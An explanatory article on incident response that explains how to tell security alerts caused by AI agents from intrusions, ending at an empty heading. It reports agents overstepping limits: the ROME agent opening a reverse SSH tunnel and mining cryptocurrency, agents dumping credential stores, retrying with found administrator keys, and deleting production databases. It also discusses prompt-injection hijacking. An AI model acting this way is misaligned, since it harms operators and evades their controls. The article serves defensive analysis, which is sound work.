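# When an AI agent's actions look like an attack: telling internal failure from outside compromise in incident response

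## Incident response and the assumption that internal systems behave predictably

Incident response is the work of detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from security incidents in computer systems. A case often begins with a single alert. Suppose a company's internal server for compiling and testing software connects in the middle of the night to an outside address it has never contacted. Monitoring software flags the connection, and someone on the security team has to work out what happened.

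For most of the field's history, an unexplained connection from a company's server had three likely causes: an outsider had broken in, an employee was misusing the server, or the software or its settings were faulty. The company may now also run an AI agent on that server. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that chooses its own steps towards a goal. The agent may have opened the connection, possibly without anyone inside or outside the company wanting it to.

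### From alert to incident

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard guide to this work, Special Publication 800-61. The current edition, Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. The server's connection, a login and a software update are all events. An alert is the notice that monitoring tools generate when an event looks as if it could harm security.

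An incident is a narrower category. It is an occurrence that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or one that breaks or is about to break a law, a security policy or an acceptable use policy. Responders usually need to analyze an alert further before declaring an incident. They can look for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that suggest an attack is imminent, under way or over. If the outside address appears on a list of servers that criminals are known to use, the connection is an indicator of compromise.

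The definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker. A breach of policy is enough, whoever or whatever commits it, so an agent that contacts a forbidden address on its own can cause an incident. But in all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give, including ransomware, phishing and a flood of connection requests, an attacker causes the incident.

Next comes triage, which Nelson and colleagues describe as a preliminary review in which the team verifies that an incident has occurred and then estimates its severity and urgency. In a closer review, the team sorts the incident by type, such as data breach or account takeover. The team searches for the root cause later, during incident analysis, when it reconstructs the sequence of events and tries to identify who was involved.

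Formal guidance lets responders determine the cause later, but in practice they need a guess much sooner. Nelson and colleagues include a characterisation of the threat actor among their suggested factors for triage. They also ask teams to weigh quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker for longer, which is only a choice if there is an attacker. In effect, triage initially sorts alerts by likely cause as well as urgency, on incomplete evidence.

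### What changed in Revision 3

The previous edition, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), arranged incident response as a cycle of four phases, from preparation to a post-incident review whose lessons informed the next round of preparation. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues argue that incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so a separate team working through a separate cycle no longer fits.

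Revision 3 replaces the phases with the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which is the whole organisation's responsibility. Detect, Respond and Recover cover incident response itself. Lessons from all six Functions go into Improvement, a category within Identify.

| Phase in the 2012 edition | Functions in Revision 3 |
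|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, with Improvement |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond and Recover, with Improvement |
| Post-incident activity | Improvement |

In practice, the difference is mostly timing. If the team learns on the first day that agents on its build servers can reach the open internet, it should pass that on immediately instead of waiting for a closing meeting two months later.

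Revision 3 also gives much less instruction on handling incidents, because Nelson and colleagues judged that the details change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one static document to cover. The 2012 edition therefore still shows better how an analyst reasons from an alert to a cause, even though NIST has replaced it.

### The inference behind conventional triage

Cichonski and colleagues note that an organisation may receive thousands or even millions of alerts a day from its intrusion sensors, and no team can investigate each one from scratch. They therefore advise teams to learn what normal activity looks like. A team records checksums of critical files (short codes that change if the file changes), measures average and peak network use by day and hour, and reads logs until unexplained entries stand out. This gives the team a baseline, a statistical picture of normal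 activity that makes deviations easier to spot. Once the team believes an incident has occurred, its initial analysis should establish, among other things, "who or what originated the incident".

This is practical advice, but it rests on an argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Internal software does what its authors wrote and what its settings allow.
2. Its normal activity therefore stays within limits that a team can learn.
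3. If a machine leaves those limits in a way that resembles an attack, the software did not choose to do so. An intruder is controlling it, an authorised person is misusing it, or there is a fault in the code, the settings or somebody's handling of them.
4. Faults rarely look purposeful. A backup job with a wrong address in its settings may try the same bad connection a thousand times. It is unlikely to connect, fetch a program, run it and then use the output to decide where to go next.

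Much of this inference depends on the fourth step. When each action in a sequence builds on the result of the one before, an analyst finds a fault hard to believe and naturally attributes the sequence to a human adversary or a program written by one.

Conventional triage allows for a good deal of uncertainty. Cichonski and colleagues warned that most profiling techniques detect incidents poorly by themselves, and that even an accurate indicator, such as a server crash or a changed file, can result from human error. They had a category for authorised users who break the rules. They also pointed out that the cause sometimes makes no difference to the first response. A company that loses its internet connection every twelve hours will use the same people and tools to diagnose the problem whether or not an attacker is responsible. Nelson and colleagues also note that anomalies "may have benign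 or malicious foundations". But the short list of causes that conventional triage considers does not include software that picks its own next step.

### Zero trust and insider threats

A security architect could fairly object that the profession stopped trusting internal systems years ago. Under the approach known as zero trust, an access request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the company network. According to NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the idea in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the name at the research firm Forrester.

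The same publication compares the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. Zero trust designers assume that an attacker is already present and move the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. A policy engine decides whether to grant access based on the identity behind the request, the condition of the device, the time, and how far the behaviour departs from earlier patterns.

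Insider-threat programmes also watch people whose access is legitimate. Nelson and colleagues recommend monitoring staff activity for unusual patterns and expect human resources to take part if the team suspects an employee of deliberately causing an incident.

Zero trust discarded trust in network location, and insider-threat programmes discarded the presumption that staff are loyal, but both still assume that an account acts for a person or for fixed code. NIST does not put it that way, and its term "subject" deliberately covers applications and other non-human entities as well as people. The assumption is an inference from what the checks test: whether the identity is genuine, whether it has permission, whether the device is in good condition, and whether the request fits past use. A failed check naturally suggests that somebody else holds the credentials or that the rightful holder has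 turned against the company, but an agent can pass all four checks and still do something that nobody wanted.

A 2020 NIST publication discusses software agents that manage network security and lists three dangers. The agent may mistake harmless activity for an attack, or an attack for harmless activity. An attacker may trick the agent into performing a task on the attacker's behalf. Or an attacker may steal the agent's credentials and impersonate it. Only the first of these can happen without an attacker. Elsewhere the publication mentions non-human entities that may act autonomously, but only when discussing who is using the network.

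Zero trust remains useful against an agent's mistakes. If the agent's account has no permission to read the payroll database, the policy engine denies the request, whatever prompted it, and logs the denial. The protection is weaker where the agent does have access. NIST acknowledges that someone with a human resources employee's valid credentials and computer may still get into the employee database, and the same holds for an agent with broad permissions. Narrow permissions limit the damage but do little to explain what prompted a request.

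### The parts of an agent

In the build server example, suppose the company's engineers have asked an agent to repair a failing software test. Five parts of the agent matter here. The harness is the software that passes the model its task, carries out its tool calls and records them. The model is a neural network that produces text, including requests to run particular commands. The harness executes these requests through a tool, in this case the command line. Each command runs under a credential, such as a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, or an API key, a secret string that identifies a program to an online service. The agent normally runs inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach.

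The result of the command goes back to the model as more text, and the model produces another request. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the harness stops it. One of the requests is to download a missing component, and the server then opens the connection that set off the alert.

Four of the five parts are conventional. The harness and the tools are ordinary programs, a credential is data with permissions attached, and a sandbox is a set of restrictions that engineers configured. If the harness sends a command to the wrong machine, the old reasoning still works, and the cause is a bug, a wrong setting, or tampering.

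The assumption does not hold for the model, because nobody wrote its individual steps in advance. Each output depends on all the text the model has received during the task, including files and web pages its operator may never have seen, and usually on some random selection, so the same task can produce different commands on two runs. An engineer who wants to know why the connection happened cannot trace it to a line of code in the model.

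A purposeful sequence of commands used to be the analyst's best clue, pointing strongly to an adversary. It is much less useful on a machine that hosts an AI agent, where it may be the agent's normal work. An agent's steps routinely resemble a plan because each one responds to the result of the last. Ordinary software also surprises its owners, and web browsers run code from strangers every day, so the difference is partly one of degree. But those surprises seldom resemble a plan, and an engineer can, at least in principle, trace them back to instructions that someone wrote.

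The credentials that AI systems use can make it harder to notice when the assumption of predictable behaviour fails. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, reports in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that AI systems create service accounts, API keys and access tokens that never appear in the response team's inventory. After a compromise, the customer cannot establish what normal behaviour for those identities would have been. Saul gives no counts, so this is a practitioner's testimony rather than a measurement. It is consistent with NIST's 2020 observation that a software agent may face a lower bar for authentication than a human user doing the same work. An AI agent varies its steps much as an employee would, but it often holds the kind of account that companies issue to a fixed program.

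A responder who leaves the agent off the list of possible causes can overestimate the probability of an attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that out of 100 alerts like this one, 20 come from outside intruders, 5 from malicious insiders, 35 from faults and 40 from agents acting on their own. Suppose also that a purposeful sequence of commands follows 90% of the alerts from intruders or insiders, 5% of those from faults and 50% of those from agents. We would then expect 44.25 alerts with such a sequence, of which 18 come from intruders, 4.5 from insiders, 1.75 from faults and 20 from agents. The probability of an adversary, either intruder or insider, is 22.5 out of 44.25, or about 51%. A responder who never considered the agent would leave out the 20 agent alerts, divide 22.5 by 24.25 and get about 93%.

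More evidence of the same sort will not correct that figure, since a cause that is missing from the list cannot gain probability.

Official guidance has only begun to account for incidents caused by an AI agent's own failure. When NIST held a workshop on AI incident management in May 2026, it gave one session to AI systems under attack and another to misuse and malfunction. That division is reasonable for a workshop, but a responder with a new alert does not yet know which category it belongs in. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a talk given there, listed the roles that AI can play in an incident: victim or target, deceiver, and force-multiplier. The deceiver and the force-multiplier serve either an attacker or a defender. An agent that causes an incident while serving neither does not clearly fit any of these roles.

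### Four candidate causes

When an agent runs on the server, the night-time connection has four possible causes. Two of them involve an adversary and together make up external compromise. The first is an outside intruder, an unauthorised person or program that entered the system by a route other than the agent, such as a stolen administrator's password. The second is a hijacked agent, whose actions an adversary directed. One way to hijack an agent is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document, web page or tool output that the agent reads and then follows. The agent then makes the connection with its own account and tools, but for the adversary's purpose.

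The other two are internal failures. An uninstructed action is a step the agent takes outside its task without direction from an adversary or from the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and sets its task and limits. For example, the agent on the build server might contact an outside service to try to make the test pass, although its task gave it no reason to leave the company network. An ordinary fault is a misconfiguration, software bug or human mistake that involves no adversary and no choice by an agent, such as a scheduled update with a mistyped address. If the operator's task did call for the download, none of the four applies, and the alert was a false positive caused by an out-of-date baseline.

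Malicious insiders are not a separate category here. An employee who misuses a personal account presents the same problem as before agents existed. If an employee steers an agent against the operator's wishes, the case counts as a hijacked agent because an adversary is directing it.

Causes can also combine. A mistake in a network rule may leave open a route that the sandbox should have closed, and the agent may then use it without being instructed to. The responder has to record both the ordinary fault and the agent's action, and correcting the rule fixes only the fault.

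## Why an agent's alert looks like an intruder's

Any of the four causes can set off the same alert on the build server, because detection tools work from the activity on a machine, and that activity can look much the same whoever or whatever is behind it. The tools rely on three main methods. Signatures match files, addresses or code that analysts have already tied to an attack. Behavioural rules match kinds of action, such as reading saved browser passwords, whichever program is responsible. Baselines flag departures from normal activity. Most products combine the three, and AI agents cause a different problem for each.

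### Signatures

Signatures work well against known malware, but an agent seldom needs malware. It uses the command line, download utilities and scripting languages that came with the machine. *Inside the OpenAI*, a commentary by the security vendor Trend Micro on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, points out that an agent using its own credentials and tools isn't malware and so doesn't resemble it.

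Human intruders were using valid credentials without malware long before AI agents were. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017), an entry in the public catalogue of attack techniques ATT&CK, which many security teams use, notes that intruders with stolen credentials may avoid malware because that makes them harder to detect. A clean malware scan therefore doesn't rule out an intruder or show that the agent was responsible.

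Signatures also match tools that both developers and intruders use. In July 2026 the security company Elastic examined a Mac whose user ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Malware scanning had flagged commercial VPN software, and a few days later it flagged a copy of ngrok, a program that makes a service on a laptop reachable from the internet. The ngrok label is defensible, since MITRE's *Protocol Tunneling* (2020) lists several intruder groups that have used ngrok. But plenty of developers use it too, so the match shows little more than that the tool was present.

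### Behavioural rules

A behavioural rule is useful only if few legitimate programs perform the action it flags. This is becoming less true because coding agents perform some of these actions.

The most direct evidence comes from the security company Sophos. Its *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines seven days of records from Windows computers in June 2026 and counts the machines on which activity started by coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, triggered Sophos' rules. Some of these rules block an action and others silently record it. Among blocking rules, credential access made up 56.2% of the hits and execution (running suspicious code) 28.8%. Among silent rules, evasion made up 38.5% and command and control (traffic that resembles an intruder's remote control of a machine) 34.0%.

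A rule that fires when a program decrypts credentials saved in a browser accounted for 42.6% of the blocking hits on credential access. The browsing feature of GStack, an add-on pack for coding agents, does this through PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, so that the agent can operate a browser session. Sophos judged the activity almost certainly benign but still thought the rule was right to fire. In another case, Claude Code closed the user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's credential stores, and listed the contents of the Windows credential manager. Sophos says the listing alone would be enough to bring in a human analyst.

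Older detection rules also flag agents. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to catch PowerShell commands that attackers had lightly disguised by formatting text in a particular way. Agents now format some of their commands similarly, and Sophos has had to tighten the rule. A separate group of rules blocked programs with poor reputation scores, but every blocked program that Sophos checked appeared harmless. These blocks will probably continue wherever agents build software, because a newly compiled program has had no time to acquire a reputation.

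In the case most relevant to triage, Codex tried to download a installer for the programming language Python from its official site. It used a Windows certificate utility that can also fetch files, and Sophos' software blocked the command. One second later the agent tried again with a different destination for the file. Ten minutes after that it tried several more variations, and then within three seconds it switched to another built-in Windows tool, which the software also blocked. Conventional triage relied most heavily on whether an actor switched methods after a failure, which, as Sophos observes, used to distinguish a human adversary from a simple script.

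Most of these examples look like agents doing what a developer had asked, which would make the alerts false positives. It is less clear why Cursor tried to write a script into the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup. Sophos' software blocked the attempt, and Sophos could not confirm the purpose without the script's contents.

Sophos reports percentages without the number of machines behind them, and it does not compare agents with human intruders or malware over the same week. Its data therefore shows which rules agents set off but not what share of all alerts they cause. Sophos calls the data a first-pass, short sample and says the shift is not large yet. It also says the trend line is clear, which seems too strong for a single week of records.

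### Ordinary steps under ATT&CK labels

Security products often sort behavioural alerts by ATT&CK tactic. MITRE defines a tactic as the adversary's goal, the reason for performing an action. All fifteen tactics describe something that "the adversary is trying" to do. An alert with one of these labels therefore implies a motive that nobody has yet established. The table covers a hypothetical repair by the agent on the build server.

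| Step | Ordinary reason for it | ATT&CK tactic it resembles | Goal that the tactic assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists files and the other hosts on the network | To find the code and the machine that runs the failing test | Discovery | Working out the victim's environment |
| Reads a stored access token | To log in to the server that holds a missing component | Credential access | Stealing account names and passwords |
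| Opens an outbound tunnel | To let an outside test service reach a program on the server | Command and control | Communicating with compromised systems to control them |
| Retries a refused command under another account | The first account lacked permission | Privilege escalation | Gaining higher-level permissions |
| Adds a program to those that run at startup | To keep a helper program running after a restart | Persistence | Maintaining a foothold |

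An agent looks most like an intruder when it handles stored tokens. MITRE's *Credentials In Files* covers adversaries who search configuration files and source code for passwords, but a legitimate program may look in the same places for the credentials it is supposed to use. Elastic notes that Claude Code retrieves its own login token from the Mac's password store with a command that prints the token on screen, and that this is documented, expected behaviour. On a different machine, security software blocked a Cursor session's attempt to dump the decrypted password store and filter the result for tokens to other services. An analyst who sees only that a coding agent touched the password store cannot tell these two cases apart.

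Retrying under another account is the step that is hardest to explain innocently. If a server refuses the agent's command and the agent finds an administrator's key in a settings file and tries again with it, the agent has gained permissions that nobody meant it to have. That is privilege escalation. The term wrongly implies that the agent was serving an intruder's goal, but this distinction may not reassure the server's owner.

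Elastic's investigation shows how much several such steps together can look like an attack. On 23 July, command-line sessions under Claude Code sent a username and password to a temporary public address and pulled spending and advertising figures from the application behind it. The same session opened a tunnel through a free Cloudflare service that publishes a local program to the internet, then installed settings to restart the tunnel after a logout or reboot. A script kept checking the login page until it responded, much as malware checks in with its controller, and one of the status messages was in Russian.

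Elastic found that the activity could have been someone running their own dashboard remotely with an agent's help, or something more serious. Reputation scores for the addresses did not settle the question, since developers and intruders use the same free tunnel services, and Elastic left the case open. The Russian message is weak evidence of an intrusion, because Russian could be the developer's language.

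The instructions that responders follow also assume an adversary. Alibaba Cloud's *CWPP security alerts*, the documentation for a product with more than 380 detection models, explains a "suspicious network connection" as an attacker using a program to receive instructions from a control server. It tells analysts to check whether an alert rated suspicious comes from a scheduled operation and, if it does, to add the activity to a list of permitted behaviour. Otherwise, they should treat the alert as urgent, the level for machines that are probably under active attack.

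An agent's download is not a scheduled operation, but it may not be an attack either. Under this procedure, the analyst can either declare a likely attack without grounds or stretch "scheduled" to cover the download, which creates a permanent exception. That exception would also cover an intruder who later does the same thing.

### Baselines

The team can in principle measure a new baseline once the agent is running, but an agent's normal activity varies so much that the new baseline may catch very little.

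Suppose the build server contacts an average of 20 outside addresses a day, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2. The team sets the alarm at 26, three standard deviations above the average. An intruder who adds 10 addresses a day raises the average to 30. If daily counts follow a bell curve, the alarm goes off on about 98% of the days when the intruder is active.

Then the company puts an agent on the server, and the average rises to 40 with a standard deviation of 15, because some tasks need no outside material and others need a lot. If the team keeps the old threshold of 26, the alarm goes off on about 82% of days with no intruder. If the team recalculates the threshold, it rises to 85, and the same intruder sets off the alarm on only about 1% of days.

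The new baseline will not stay accurate for long either, because the agent's behavior changes when engineers give it a different project, connect it to a new tool or replace its model. If the software updates the baseline automatically, and the agent contacts a forbidden address every night for a month, the software will come to treat that connection as normal.

Valid credentials make an agent even harder to tell from an intruder. MITRE's advice for detecting misuse of valid accounts includes watching for service accounts that depart from their expected patterns, log in at unusual times or start unexpected programs. That is sensible for a backup job, which does the same thing every night, but an agent on the same kind of account may do all of those things on a normal working day. Saul's experience at Amazon suggests that the response team may not even know the account exists.

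Sysdig (2026), another security vendor, wrote in March that no established detection layer could recognise normal agent behaviour, let alone an attack at that level. Sysdig had a commercial reason to say so, since it was introducing its own work on the problem. But such a layer probably could not have existed yet, because companies had only recently begun running agents on so many machines.

### What an alert now means

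A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows the effect on triage. Suppose a detector watches a company's machines. Before the company uses agents, the detector produces 1.6 alerts from outside intruders and 0.4 from ordinary faults per 1,000 machine-months, where a machine-month is one machine watched for one month. The probability that a given alert came from an intruder is the rate of intruder alerts divided by the rate of all alerts, which is 1.6 ÷ 2.0, or 80%.

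The company then introduces agents. They cause 2.4 alerts by doing things they weren't instructed to do and another 0.4 when an adversary hijacks them. Intruders and faults cause as many alerts as before.

| Cause | Alerts before agents | Share | Alerts with agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | 1.6 | 80% | 1.6 | 33% |
| Ordinary fault | 0.4 | 20% | 0.4 | 8% |
| Uninstructed action | 0 | 0% | 2.4 | 50% |
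| Hijacked agent | 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 8% |
| Total | 2.0 | 100% | 4.8 | 100%, before rounding |

The detector has the same rules and still catches the same 1.6 intruders, but the share of alerts caused by intruders has fallen from four in five to one in three. If we count hijacked agents as well, the probability that an alert indicates external compromise is 2.0 ÷ 4.8, or about 42%.

This example overstates the intruder's share of alerts because it leaves out agents that set off alerts while doing what their operators asked, as most of the agents in the Sophos data seem to have been. If those agents added 5 alerts per 1,000 machine-months, the intruder's share would fall to 1.6 ÷ 9.8, or about 16%.

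### Two ways to get it wrong

For a company with 10,000 machines, the table implies 48 alerts a month: 16 from intruders, 4 from hijacked agents, 24 from uninstructed actions and 4 from faults. Before agents there were 20, of which 16 came from intruders.

A team that still treats all 48 alerts as probable intrusions will be wrong 28 times a month, up from 4. Each time, it can spend days searching for an entry point that does not exist. It may also rebuild the server, replace its passwords and tell customers about a breach. If the team then restarts the agent with the same task and permissions, the agent can do the same thing again, because the team has not fixed what caused the first alert.

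After a few months of false alarms from coding agents, analysts will be tempted to make the opposite mistake and close alerts as "just the agent". A team that did this for all 48 alerts would be right about the largest single group but would miss 20 adversaries a month. This seems the more dangerous mistake, because an intruder can carry on after an analyst closes the alert, whereas a false alarm eventually ends when the search finds nothing.

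Signs of an AI agent in the records do not make it safe to dismiss an alert, because intruders use agents too. According to MITRE, the intruders who breached Mexican government systems had Claude Code log in to their victims' machines with stolen credentials. An intruder's own agent counts as an outside intruder in the table, but its commands may look very much like those of an agent the company installed. Elastic advises teams not to automatically close alerts about exposed credentials, tunnels or startup programs just because Claude Code or Cursor started the activity. Sophos likewise warns that an action is not safe merely because an AI agent performed it.

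### What the published counts show

It would help to know the real proportions, but the available counts measure something else.

The most prominent study, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), comes from the data security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, the security press and practitioners' own reports. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They kept the 344 cases relevant to businesses and report that in 188 of them, an autonomous AI system did harm with no attacker involved.

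In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, ran into a credential problem in what should have been a test environment. It deleted the company's production database and the backups in nine seconds. At Amazon Web Services, an internal agent troubleshooting a production environment deleted and recreated part of it, causing an outage of about 13 hours. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 such cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they attribute to companies letting agents act unattended. Wider use and greater press interest would also raise the count, and the study does not separate these effects.

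The study's figures of 188 and 344 don't establish that 55% of agent incidents have no attacker. In a longer version, Halamish and Tokarev describe all 344 as cases of agent-inflicted damage, which suggests that the other 156 may differ in the harm done rather than in having an attacker. They don't explain in either version what those 156 were. The three published categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, and they don't say whether a case can appear in more than one. Some examples also look like ordinary faults. For instance, they list an exposure of customer records at Sears, which they attribute to badly configured storage or access controls behind an AI chatbot.

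Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their records favour public, dramatic incidents. Engineers will respond to a deleted database whether or not a detector fires, but a strange connection at night that did no harm will rarely make the news. A more fundamental problem for responders is that a collection of AI incidents leaves out ordinary break-ins where no AI was involved, which are most of the competing explanations for an alert. Even a perfect version of this dataset therefore could not give the probability that the next alert comes from an intruder.

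An older figure has the same gap. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis by In-Q-Tel, an investment firm serving US intelligence agencies, and BNH.AI. Of the 169 publicly reported AI incidents it covered between 1988 and 2021, 95% did not involve an attacker. The unintentional failures in In-Q-Tel's scheme include discrimination, user error and models that degrade as their data changes. Few of those would set off a security alert, and the period ends before companies ran language-model agents with command-line access. The figure is useful mainly as evidence that AI systems were failing without an attacker well before agents arrived.

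Surveys don't show how many agent incidents are attacks and how many are mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that 53% of organisations in one survey had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. These figures count organisations rather than incidents, and an "incident involving an agent" could be a hijacking or a mistake. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey.

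The counts show that agents cause serious damage without an adversary often enough that responders should expect it. They don't show whether uninstructed actions cause 50% of a detector's alerts, as in the invented example, or 5%. To find out, a company will probably have to record what turned out to cause each of its own alerts for about a year.

### Would better behavioural analytics solve it?

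Security vendors tend to answer that better detection is enough. Trend Micro, which sells products that monitor agents, argues that an agent's behaviour is the one reliable sign of trouble. It recommends watching for unexpected tool calls, connections to new hosts and data leaving its intended scope.

Sophos reduced false positives from its old PowerShell rule by making it more precise, and other rules can probably be improved the same way. A company can also give each agent its own account, so that the agent's varied activity does not widen the baseline for everything else on the server. If an agent needs to reach only three outside addresses, a connection to a fourth is a clear anomaly. Behavioural detection should therefore work well for agents with narrow jobs, but it will work less well for a general coding agent, which is useful largely because its operator does not have to list in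 advance what it may need.

Suppose, using the same invented figures, that a better detector drops three-quarters of the alerts from uninstructed actions and still catches every intruder. The total falls from 4.8 to 3.0, and the intruder's share rises from 33% to 53%. Dropping all of them would raise it to 67%, since alerts from faults and hijacked agents would remain. Both results assume that the detector never mistakes an intruder for an agent. If the detector that drops three-quarters of the alerts from uninstructed actions also drops a quarter of the intruders' alerts because they use the same tools, the share is 1.2 ÷ 2.6, or 46%, and the team never hears about one intruder in four. Dropping alerts from uninstructed actions is also risky because some of those actions do serious harm.

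The main reason for doubt is in Trend Micro's own article, which says that telemetry (the records that machines, networks and identity systems produce) shows behaviour but not intent, and that a defender cannot distinguish an agent that strayed by accident from a hostile one. Better analytics can find abnormal activity sooner, which is valuable, but they don't establish who or what caused it.

Elastic's detection rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* flags AI tools that read sensitive files. Elastic advises analysts to find out whether the user would expect the access and whether the company has authorised the tool. It also suggests checking the agent's configuration files for instructions that would let it scan files on its own. The analyst has to get some of these answers from people and from the agent's own files.

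If a hijacked agent and an agent acting on its own run the same commands, at the same speed, under the same account, they leave the same machine and network records, so no analysis of those records can distinguish the two. The difference may lie in what the agent read before it acted, and the responder needs the harness's records to see that.

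## Tracing an alert to the agent

To connect an alert with an agent, a responder has to match records of what the network or machine did with records of what the agent was doing at the time. In the clearest published example, a team was training an agent and did not at first suspect the agent.

### The ROME case

ROME is an open-source agent for programming and other command-line work. Its developers describe it in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report mostly about training methods. They trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in a sandbox, an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

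Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers, and the team met urgently. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or reach resources on the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, which uses a machine's processing power to earn digital money. The team treated the burst as a conventional security incident. It mentions misconfigured egress controls (the rules on outgoing traffic) and external compromise as possible explanations, but does not mention suspecting the agent early on.

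The violations then recurred over several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. This made a single break-in or a one-off mistake less likely, but it did not rule out either. An intruder with a foothold can come and go, and a gap in the rules for outgoing traffic causes no alert until something uses it.

The team changed its diagnosis after comparing the firewall's timestamps with its system telemetry and the records of the training runs. The abnormal traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model logs for those episodes, the team saw the agent start the tool calls and code that led to the traffic. In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that gives someone outside remote access to the machine. It also used graphics processors meant for training to mine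 cryptocurrency.

The team concluded that the task prompts contained no request for tunnelling or mining and that the tasks did not require either. It described the behaviour as a side effect of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning, which makes it an uninstructed action.

The first suspicion may still have been partly right. According to *Let It Flow*, the training system restricts each sandbox's network access, and a proxy enforces the rules on outgoing traffic. The team does not explain how the tunnel reached an external address anyway. If a rule was missing or wrong, there was also an ordinary fault.

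The team was also lucky to have detailed records of the agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning requires a trajectory, the sequence of actions and results, for every attempt, so the developers had these records whether or not they had planned for a security investigation. A company that runs an agent without training it may have kept much less.

### Could someone have poisoned the task?

The team based its conclusion largely on the prompts, which would not reveal a prompt injection in material the agent read later. An adversary could have planted an instruction anywhere in the public material that ROME's developers used to build programming tasks. That material included terminal sessions from developer forums, as well as bug reports and proposed code changes from more than 20,000 software repositories.

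The developers were aware of this kind of attack, and in response to the incident they built safety tests that plant harmful material in prompts, repositories and tool descriptions. But in describing the original alerts, they do not report searching the affected repositories or tool outputs for planted instructions. They did check their tasks extensively, confirming that the code compiled, the tests passed and the tests matched the task, but a repository with a hidden instruction could pass all those checks. They also say they verified the security of their training data, but do not say whether that covered these episodes.

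A compromised software package is even harder to rule out. Suppose the agent runs an ordinary installation command and the package contains a hidden mining program. The firewall alert will coincide with the tool call, and the agent will have started the step that led to the traffic, but the package's author chose to mine. The text of the command would help. A command that sets up a tunnel or starts a mining program by name points to the agent, whereas a plain installation followed by unexplained traffic points to the package. The developers write that the agent "established and used" the tunnel, which suggests that they saw a command of the first kind, but they do not print it.

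Mining normally pays into a digital wallet, and a tunnel connects to another machine, but the developers identify neither the wallet nor the machine's address. If either had appeared in earlier criminal campaigns, a poisoned package would be much more likely, particularly since intruders often use stolen cloud servers for mining. The developers also don't say whether the affected episodes had a repository or package in common, which they could have checked by comparing them.

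The published evidence gives good reason to attribute the traffic to the agent's tool calls, but it doesn't rule out a poisoned task or package. The best explanation still seems to be that the agent acted without instructions to mine, because the team had the full logs and an explicit instruction would have been fairly easy to spot in them.

However, the account reproduces none of those logs, so readers have to trust the team's interpretation of them. It also doesn't compare the model before and after training, which would be needed to support the further claim that reinforcement learning produced the behaviour.

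### What a match in time is worth

In the previous section's calculation, which used invented numbers, the detector produced 4.8 alerts per 1,000 machine-months. Suppose also that an alert coincides with one of the agent's tool calls 95% of the time if the agent caused it, and 5% of the time otherwise.

| Cause | Alerts | Chance of a match | Alerts with a match | Share of matched alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
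| Uninstructed action | 2.4 | 95% | 2.28 | 83% |
| Hijacked agent | 0.4 | 95% | 0.38 | 14% |
| Outside intruder | 1.6 | 5% | 0.08 | 3% |
| Ordinary fault | 0.4 | 5% | 0.02 | 1% |
| Total | 4.8 | | 2.76 | 100%, before rounding |

After a match, the probability that the agent produced the activity is about 96%. The probability of external compromise falls from 42% to 17%, and almost all of that 17% is the chance that the agent was hijacked. The odds of malfunction to hijacking stay at six to one (2.4 to 0.4 before the check, 2.28 to 0.38 after it) because both causes produce a match equally often. Further matches of the same kind therefore won't help distinguish malfunction from hijacking.

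The absence of a match is informative too. Of the 2.04 alerts without one, 1.52 come from intruders, or about 75%.

These results depend heavily on the 5% chance of a coincidental match. Suppose the team counts a match whenever an alert comes within 30 seconds after a tool call starts. If the agent starts a call every ten minutes, a random moment has a 5% chance of matching. If it starts one every 50 seconds, the chance is 60%, and the intruder's share of matched alerts rises from 3% to 25%. A team can estimate this chance from its own records by shifting the alert times at random and counting how many still match. ROME's developers report a consistent match but give no counts.

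The assumption fails for the compromised package. Its traffic starts when the agent runs the installation command, so traffic from this kind of attack almost always matches the agent's tool calls.

An agent can also cause an alert that doesn't match anything it was doing at the time. If it sets a program to run at startup, that program may make the connection that triggers the alert hours later, when the agent is idle or has finished its task. The responder then needs a record of what created the startup entry.

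### The AI Security Institute's incident

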